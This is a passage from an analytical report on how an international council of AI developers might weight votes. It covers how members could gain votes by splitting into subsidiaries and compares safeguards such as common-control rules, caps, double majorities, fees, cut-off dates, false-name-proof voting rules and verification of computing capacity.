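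The proposal failed in September 2007. It won 17 of the 32 yes-or-no votes from participating members, or 53%, and 26% of all votes were negative. Countries could revise their votes after changes to the text, and the proposal passed in March 2008. It had the support of 24 of 32 participating members, and only 14% of all votes were negative.

The published totals allow a rough test of whether the newcomers changed the final result. Ecuador, one of the eleven newcomers, voted no, so at most ten of the yes votes came from the group. Without the eleven, the proposal would still have had at least 14 of 21 votes, exactly two-thirds. If all eleven had been among the yes votes, that figure would have been 13, just short of two-thirds. The newcomers' upgraded status made no difference to the second test, which also counted observers' votes.

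The surge in participating members therefore probably did not decide the outcome by itself. The calculation cannot measure influence inside national committees, where a few new companies might have changed a country's vote. It also covers only one ballot, and whether the surge was decisive in that ballot depends on a single newcomer's no vote.

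## Which safeguards against splitting work, and what do they cost?

Founders can choose a rule under which extra members bring no extra votes, or find out who controls each member and count related members as one. They can also make it slower or more expensive to create new members, which discourages some members from splitting but stops few determined ones.

### The four developers when A holds four seats

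Suppose A divides its 40 units of computing capacity equally among four subsidiaries, and the council admits all of them. The table gives A's share of the votes and its chance of deciding a question, assuming its subsidiaries always vote together and the other developers vote by coin toss. A decision needs more than half of the votes held by members. Under the double majority, it needs the support of more than half of the members, and those supporters must hold more than half of the capacity.

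| Rule | All join, A has one seat | All join, A has four seats | B stays out, A has one seat | B stays out, A has four seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 25%, 3/8 | 57.1%, decides alone | 33.3%, 1/2 | 66.7%, decides alone |
| Square root of capacity | 32.5%, 1/2 | 49.1%, 3/4 | 45.3%, 1/2 | 62.4%, decides alone |
| Proportional to capacity | 40%, 5/8 | 40%, 5/8 | 57.1%, decides alone | 57.1%, decides alone |
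| Proportional, with at most 25 votes per member | 31.3%, 1/2 | 42.1%, 3/4 | 45.5%, 1/2 | 57.1%, decides alone |
| Double majority | 1 of 4 members, 3/8 | 4 of 7 members, 3/4 | 1 of 3 members, 3/4 | 4 of 6 members, decides alone |

Only proportional votes give A the same influence whether or not it splits. When A splits, its combined Shapley-Shubik index falls from 5/12 to about 0.36, but its chance of deciding a question stays at 5/8 because its subsidiaries vote together.

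With equal votes, A's four seats out of seven give it complete control. With square-root votes, A is just short of a majority, so it needs one partner, and B, C and D can outvote it only if all three agree. Under the double majority, B, C and D could pass a proposal against A's wishes before the split, but afterwards they are only three of seven members, so A has a veto. D loses all its influence, because A and D together have exactly half of the capacity and a proposal needs more than half.

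If B stays out, A decides everything alone under all five rules once it has four seats, and under proportional votes it needs only one. Proportional votes resist splitting even if the council doesn't check who owns each member, but they concentrate power in the largest member, especially when a big rival is missing. Rules that favour smaller members can restrain A when B is missing, but they give A a reason to split unless the council checks ownership. If the council counted A's subsidiaries as one member, every result would be the same as when A has one seat.

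Extra votes for small members do not always give them extra power. Square-root votes raise D's share from 10% to 16.3%, but reduce its chance of deciding a question from 1/8 to zero, because any two of the other three developers can now pass a proposal without it. Equal votes or a double majority would give D more influence, provided that A has only one seat.

### Counting related members as one

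The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a rule on common control. W3C's *Process Document* (2023) treats two members as related if one is a subsidiary of the other, both are subsidiaries of the same organisation, or they have an employment or consulting contract that affects their participation. Related members must disclose the relationship. They share one vote in a working group and one ballot in elections to W3C's two elected bodies, and they can nominate only one candidate.

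W3C tries to avoid votes, so its rule also covers decisions by consensus. A chair who goes ahead despite objections should know which participants work for the same or related members and weigh their views accordingly. Without this provision, A could have four subsidiaries raise the same objection to make opposition look broad.

Such rules need careful drafting. W3C settles formal objections in a special council, where identical ballots from two people with the same affiliation count as one. W3C replaced its 2023 rules in August 2025 (W3C, 2025) but kept this clause. At an October meeting, a participant pointed out that the clause mentions only two people, although more can sometimes share an affiliation (W3C, *Minutes*, 2025).

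The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) combines weighted voting with a rule for members under common control. Under the directives that ETSI (2026) brought into force on 1 September, a corporate group can have several members, but the General Assembly counts only the group's last vote when members vote individually. One member of the group pays dues based on the whole group's turnover, and each additional member pays a flat administrative fee. A multinational can therefore send engineers from several subsidiaries without gaining votes.

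The rule matters because ETSI gives smaller companies more votes relative to their turnover. A company with up to €135 million in relevant turnover normally has 4 votes, and one with more than €8 billion has 29. A group with €10 billion would have 29 votes as one company but 100 if it could count as ten companies with €1 billion each.

ETSI is less strict with governments. A government can decide which of its country's other public bodies belong to its group. Those in the group share the government's vote, and the rest can join as individual members with 3 votes each. A government with the maximum of 29 votes could therefore more than double its country's total by leaving ten agencies outside its group, if they all joined and voted with it. The other members could object to admitting the agencies, but the definition of a group would not prevent the split.

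Both organisations rely on members to declare their relationships. That is reasonable for subsidiaries, which usually appear in company accounts, but less so for private agreements about how to vote.

### Who controls an AI developer?

ETSI defines a corporate group as companies under common control that share consolidated accounts. This works well for A's four subsidiaries, but less well for AI companies that depend on one another without being parent and subsidiary. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, for example, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The two companies would normally be separate groups under ETSI's definition. W3C's definition of a subsidiary includes "effective control" without majority ownership, but a minority stake and a supply contract might not meet that test either.

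Suppose A owns 30% of D and supplies nearly all its computing capacity. If D is afraid to oppose A, the two will vote together with 50 of the 100 votes, so B and C cannot reach 51 and A has a veto. With proportional votes, classifying A and D as one member would not change this, because they would still have 50 votes. With equal votes, treating them as one member would reduce their share from two votes out of four to one out of three. The definition of control therefore matters much more under rules that favour small members.

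A shareholding threshold is easy to apply but can be a poor measure of influence. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 without voting rights or a board seat. In 2021, a Chinese state-backed investor bought only 1% of one of ByteDance's main subsidiaries and gained the right to appoint a director. A better test would be based on who can appoint directors, veto major decisions or instruct the company how to vote, but it would take longer to apply and leave more room for disputes.

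The council needs a narrow test for when a cloud contract makes a developer its supplier's affiliate. If buying computing capacity from A were enough, B, C and D could all lose their separate votes even though they compete with A. The council could instead ask whether A could cut off a developer at short notice and whether that developer had another supplier. It could then require A to guarantee supply regardless of how its customers voted.

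State influence is harder to deal with because any government can regulate the companies in its territory. Counting companies as one whenever they answer to the same government could turn a council of developers into a council of states. Founders could instead count them as one only if they are state-owned or if the government has told them how to vote on that issue. This rule would still depend on disclosure, which the government might forbid.

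A joint venture can also create an extra seat. If A and B each own half of a new developer, E, neither has a majority, so a simple ownership test treats E as independent. The council could refuse E a vote while its owners have seats, or require A and B to agree on which of them counts E as part of its group. If a joint venture also has an independent minority partner, either rule could leave that partner without a say.

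Members should not decide these cases by an ordinary vote, because B and C would gain from a finding that A and D were related, whatever the evidence. An independent panel with access to contracts and shareholder agreements would be more credible, although companies might hesitate to show the panel commercially sensitive documents.

### Caps on a group's votes

A cap on votes guards against splitting only if it applies to the combined votes of all members under common control. With a limit of 25 votes per member, A can raise its chance of deciding a question from 1/2 to 3/4 by splitting. If the same limit applies to each corporate group, A's chance stays at 1/2, even if B is missing.

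If a body based votes on computing capacity, a cap would also weaken the incentive to build more of it. A and B would already be at the limit, so they would gain no votes from another data centre. C would still gain votes by expanding until it reached 25.

A cap gives the largest developers less reason to join, and it can leave small members without influence. With a limit of 25 votes per group, any two of A, B and C can pass a proposal, and D's vote never matters when all four join.

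A cap on the number of votes is safer than a cap on the share of votes when membership is uncertain. A rule that no group may have more than 30% of the votes would fail with only three members, because their shares could total at most 90%. ETSI avoids this by fixing its maximum weight at 29 votes. It applies the same maximum to companies with turnover above €8 billion and governments of countries with GDP above €800 billion, so companies and states are on a single scale.

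### Requiring a majority of members as well

Double majorities are common in organisations that weight votes. As Forethought notes, amending the rules of the International Development Association, the World Bank's lender to the poorest countries, requires three-fifths of the members and four-fifths of the votes. Amending those of the International Finance Corporation, the bank's arm for private investment, requires three-fifths of the members and 85% of the votes.

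Such a rule prevents one large member from passing a proposal alone, but a large member can still gain a veto by splitting. If decisions need the support of more than half of the members, an actor can block them by holding as many seats as all the others combined. In the four-developer council, A would need only three seats. Raising the requirement to three-fifths of the members would not change that number, but in an organisation with 150 other members it would reduce the seats needed to block a decision from 150 to 101.

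A double majority therefore protects quite well against splitting in a large organisation of states, where new states rarely appear and existing members can refuse to recognise them, but it is vulnerable in a small council of companies unless the count of members treats related companies as one.

Founders could instead divide members into groups and require a majority in each, as the Seabed Authority's Council does. This limits the effect of splitting to one group, but a small group may be easy to capture. If C and D formed a separate group for smaller developers, A could place two small subsidiaries in it and block any proposal C and D supported.

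### Entry fees and minimum sizes

An entry fee makes each new member more expensive, but a fee high enough to deter a large actor may exclude a small one. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) studies this problem in online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. In its model, participants can divide their tokens among several accounts, but each account costs tokens, which leaves fewer to vote with.

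The same model can test square-root votes in the four-developer council. If each seat costs $s$ units of capacity, an actor of size $x$ with $k$ equal seats has

$$k\sqrt{\frac{x}{k}-s}$$

votes. This is largest when $k=x/(2s)$, so each seat costs as much as it keeps. The total is then $x/(2\sqrt{s})$, which is proportional to the actor's size. For large actors, fees therefore turn a square-root rule back into a proportional one.

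With a fee of 10 units, A would have 5.5 votes with one seat and 6.3 with two, so it would still split. The fee would use up all of D's capacity and leave it with no votes. To make one seat A's best choice, the fee would have to be at least 13.3 units, which is more than D has. Real fees are paid in money rather than computing capacity, but the problem is the same because A can afford a given fee more easily than D.

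Charging only for additional members, as ETSI does with its administrative fee, would spare D. But the council would have to know which members belonged to the same group, and if it knew that, it could give the group one vote instead.

Minimum sizes have a similar weakness. Gafni and colleagues note that a member cannot split if it has less than twice the minimum size. Preventing A from splitting would therefore require a minimum above 20 units, which would exclude C and D.

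### Cut-off dates and waiting periods

A cut-off date prevents an actor from creating members after it learns that an important vote is coming. The council could restrict voting on a proposal to members that joined before the proposal appeared on the agenda. Such a rule would have stopped countries from gaining extra influence over the Office Open XML ballot by upgrading their membership shortly before it.

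ETSI approves new members in four online polls a year. Applicants must pay their dues before the poll and can vote only after approval. Any unresolved objection goes to the General Assembly. This process gives members a chance to examine a sudden group of applicants. But the delay can be short, and a company that joins in the last poll pays only a quarter of the annual dues. A member that gives notice after 30 September must also pay for the following year, so a brief membership costs more.

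Cut-off dates do little against an actor that plans ahead, since A could register four subsidiaries years before it needed them. They also delay honest newcomers. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes a similar finding by Friedman and Resnick that in online communities where people can easily change their names, members have to distrust every newcomer. This is inefficient because most newcomers may be honest.

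Founders could also require a member that divides after joining to share its original votes among its parts. This would protect any voting rule against existing members that divide openly. It would not stop A from secretly backing a new company, and it would be unfair if a court broke A up into independent competitors that deserved votes of their own.

When turnout is low, a small group of extra members can decide a vote, even if they joined on time. W3C's 2025 rules set much higher thresholds for some appeal votes when few members take part, according to PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates*. The higher thresholds make it harder for a few coordinated members to win, but also for ordinary members to overturn a decision that few others care about.

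### Voting rules that need no identity checks

Computer scientists have looked for voting rules that work even if nobody can tell who cast each vote. A rule is false-name-proof if no voter can gain by casting extra votes under other names. It satisfies participation if no voter can gain by not voting.

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows how restrictive these conditions are. Suppose one voter casts a second, identical vote. The result cannot be better for that voter, or the rule would reward false names. It cannot be worse either, because the second vote could come from a real person with the same preferences, who would then do better by staying away. If voters are never indifferent between two outcomes, the result must therefore stay the same. This means the rule can depend on which preferences people hold, but not on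 how many people hold them.

On a yes-or-no question, the rule's outcome can depend only on whether the vote is unanimously yes, unanimously no, or divided. If the rule treats yes and no alike, a coin toss must decide every divided vote, even one of 99 to 1.

In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) identified every rule, including those that use chance, that meets both conditions and treats all options alike. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin between them if voters disagree. A rule that is fully proof against false names can therefore respond only slightly to what voters want.

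Founders can avoid the coin toss by favouring one side in advance. They can require unanimity, so that a single no vote blocks a proposal, or let a single yes vote pass it. Splitting gives an actor no added control over the outcome under either rule. For example, a body could let any member trigger an inspection but require unanimity to weaken a safety limit. The drawback is that one member could demand inspections just to burden a rival, or refuse to relax a limit that everyone else thought unnecessary.

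Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe an earlier result by Fioravanti and Massó that extends these two rules to packages of measures. Each measure passes either with one vote or only with everyone's support. The extension works if members judge each measure separately, but it can fail if, say, B would accept a pause only together with inspections. Once such preferences are possible, no rule can satisfy both conditions, allow every package, treat all measures alike and use only each member's favourite package.

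Identities that cost something make better rules possible. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume that each voter gets one free vote, that winning is worth 1 and that every extra vote costs $c$. If there are $x$ yes votes and $y$ no votes, with $x\ge y>0$, the best rule chooses yes with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac12+c(x-y)\right\}$$

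An option with unanimous support always wins. An extra vote costs $c$ and raises a side's chance of winning by at most $c$, so it is never worth more than it costs. If $c$ is at least 1/2, the rule is ordinary majority rule.

In very large bodies, the side with more voters almost always wins under the rule, even if $c$ is small, because close results become rare. In a body of 38 equal members who vote by coin toss, with $c=0.1$, the smaller side would win about 9% of the time. The majority wins less reliably in small councils. Suppose winning a vote on a pause is worth $1 billion to a developer and an extra seat costs $1 million. If the four developers divide three to one, the majority wins only 50.2% of the time under the rule. Ordinary majority rule would be safe from splitting only if each extra vote cost at least $500 million.

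The required cost would be even higher if one registration fee bought a vote on many decisions. Allies can also share the cost. In Wagman and Conitzer's example, two voters favor a proposal, two oppose it, and an extra vote costs $c = 0.15$. If both yes voters cast an extra vote, their chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, so each gains 0.3 at a cost of 0.15.

Preventing such agreements requires a much less responsive rule. If $c$ is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring yes, the best rule that prevents them chooses the losing side at least 40% of the time in very large bodies.

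These results are evidence against anonymous voting, but they do not rule out weighted voting in an international body. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* also describes Douceur's finding that false identities are practically impossible to prevent unless a central authority vouches for participants. An AI council can be that authority because it decides whom to admit, but it is harder for the council to recognise that four genuine companies have the same owner. Giving members votes in proportion to their capacity avoids much of that task, but the council then has to measure capacity reliably.

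### Checking the computing capacity behind the votes

When votes depend on computing capacity, the council can refuse to count any chips a member cannot prove it has. Enforcing a limit on capacity is different because inspectors have to look for chips that members want to hide.

Public estimates of computing performance are too incomplete to use for setting votes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the performance in its dataset, but estimated that the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world total. The true US share could be well above or below 75% if the missing systems are distributed differently.

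A register of chips would be more reliable. The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A council could use the same register to allocate votes, and verify it by comparing serial numbers with manufacturers' sales records and inspecting a random sample of sites. Electricity use provides another check. Running 100,000 H100 chips and their supporting equipment takes roughly 150 megawatts, so a data centre with a much smaller supply could not power that many.

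Inspectors would also need to check that members did not present the same chips at two sites. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software that can estimate a chip's location from the time its signals take to reach the company's servers. The software could help show which country a chip is in, but not who controls it or what it is doing.

Rented capacity must count only once. Suppose D rents 10 of A's 40 units. If both developers count those 10 units, A keeps its 40 votes, D's total rises from 10 to 20, and the council's total rises from 100 to 110. A and D together then have 60 of the 110 votes, enough to pass a proposal, when before they had only half. ETSI prevents similar double counting by excluding sales between companies in the same group when it calculates turnover.

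ETSI also uses the same turnover figure to set votes and dues, so a company that exaggerates its turnover to gain votes may have to pay more. An AI council could charge members for each unit of capacity they declare. The charge would have to be large compared with the value of a vote, and it would deter exaggeration less near a threshold, where a few extra units could change who wins.

Even with an accurate count of chips, founders need a formula to convert them into common units before assigning votes, because chips differ in speed, memory and the tasks they do well. A formula that favoured the newest chips would help whoever could buy them first, and export controls could then affect a rival's votes as well as its technology. The council would also have to decide whether to count military systems, which governments might refuse to open to inspectors even if refusing meant losing votes.
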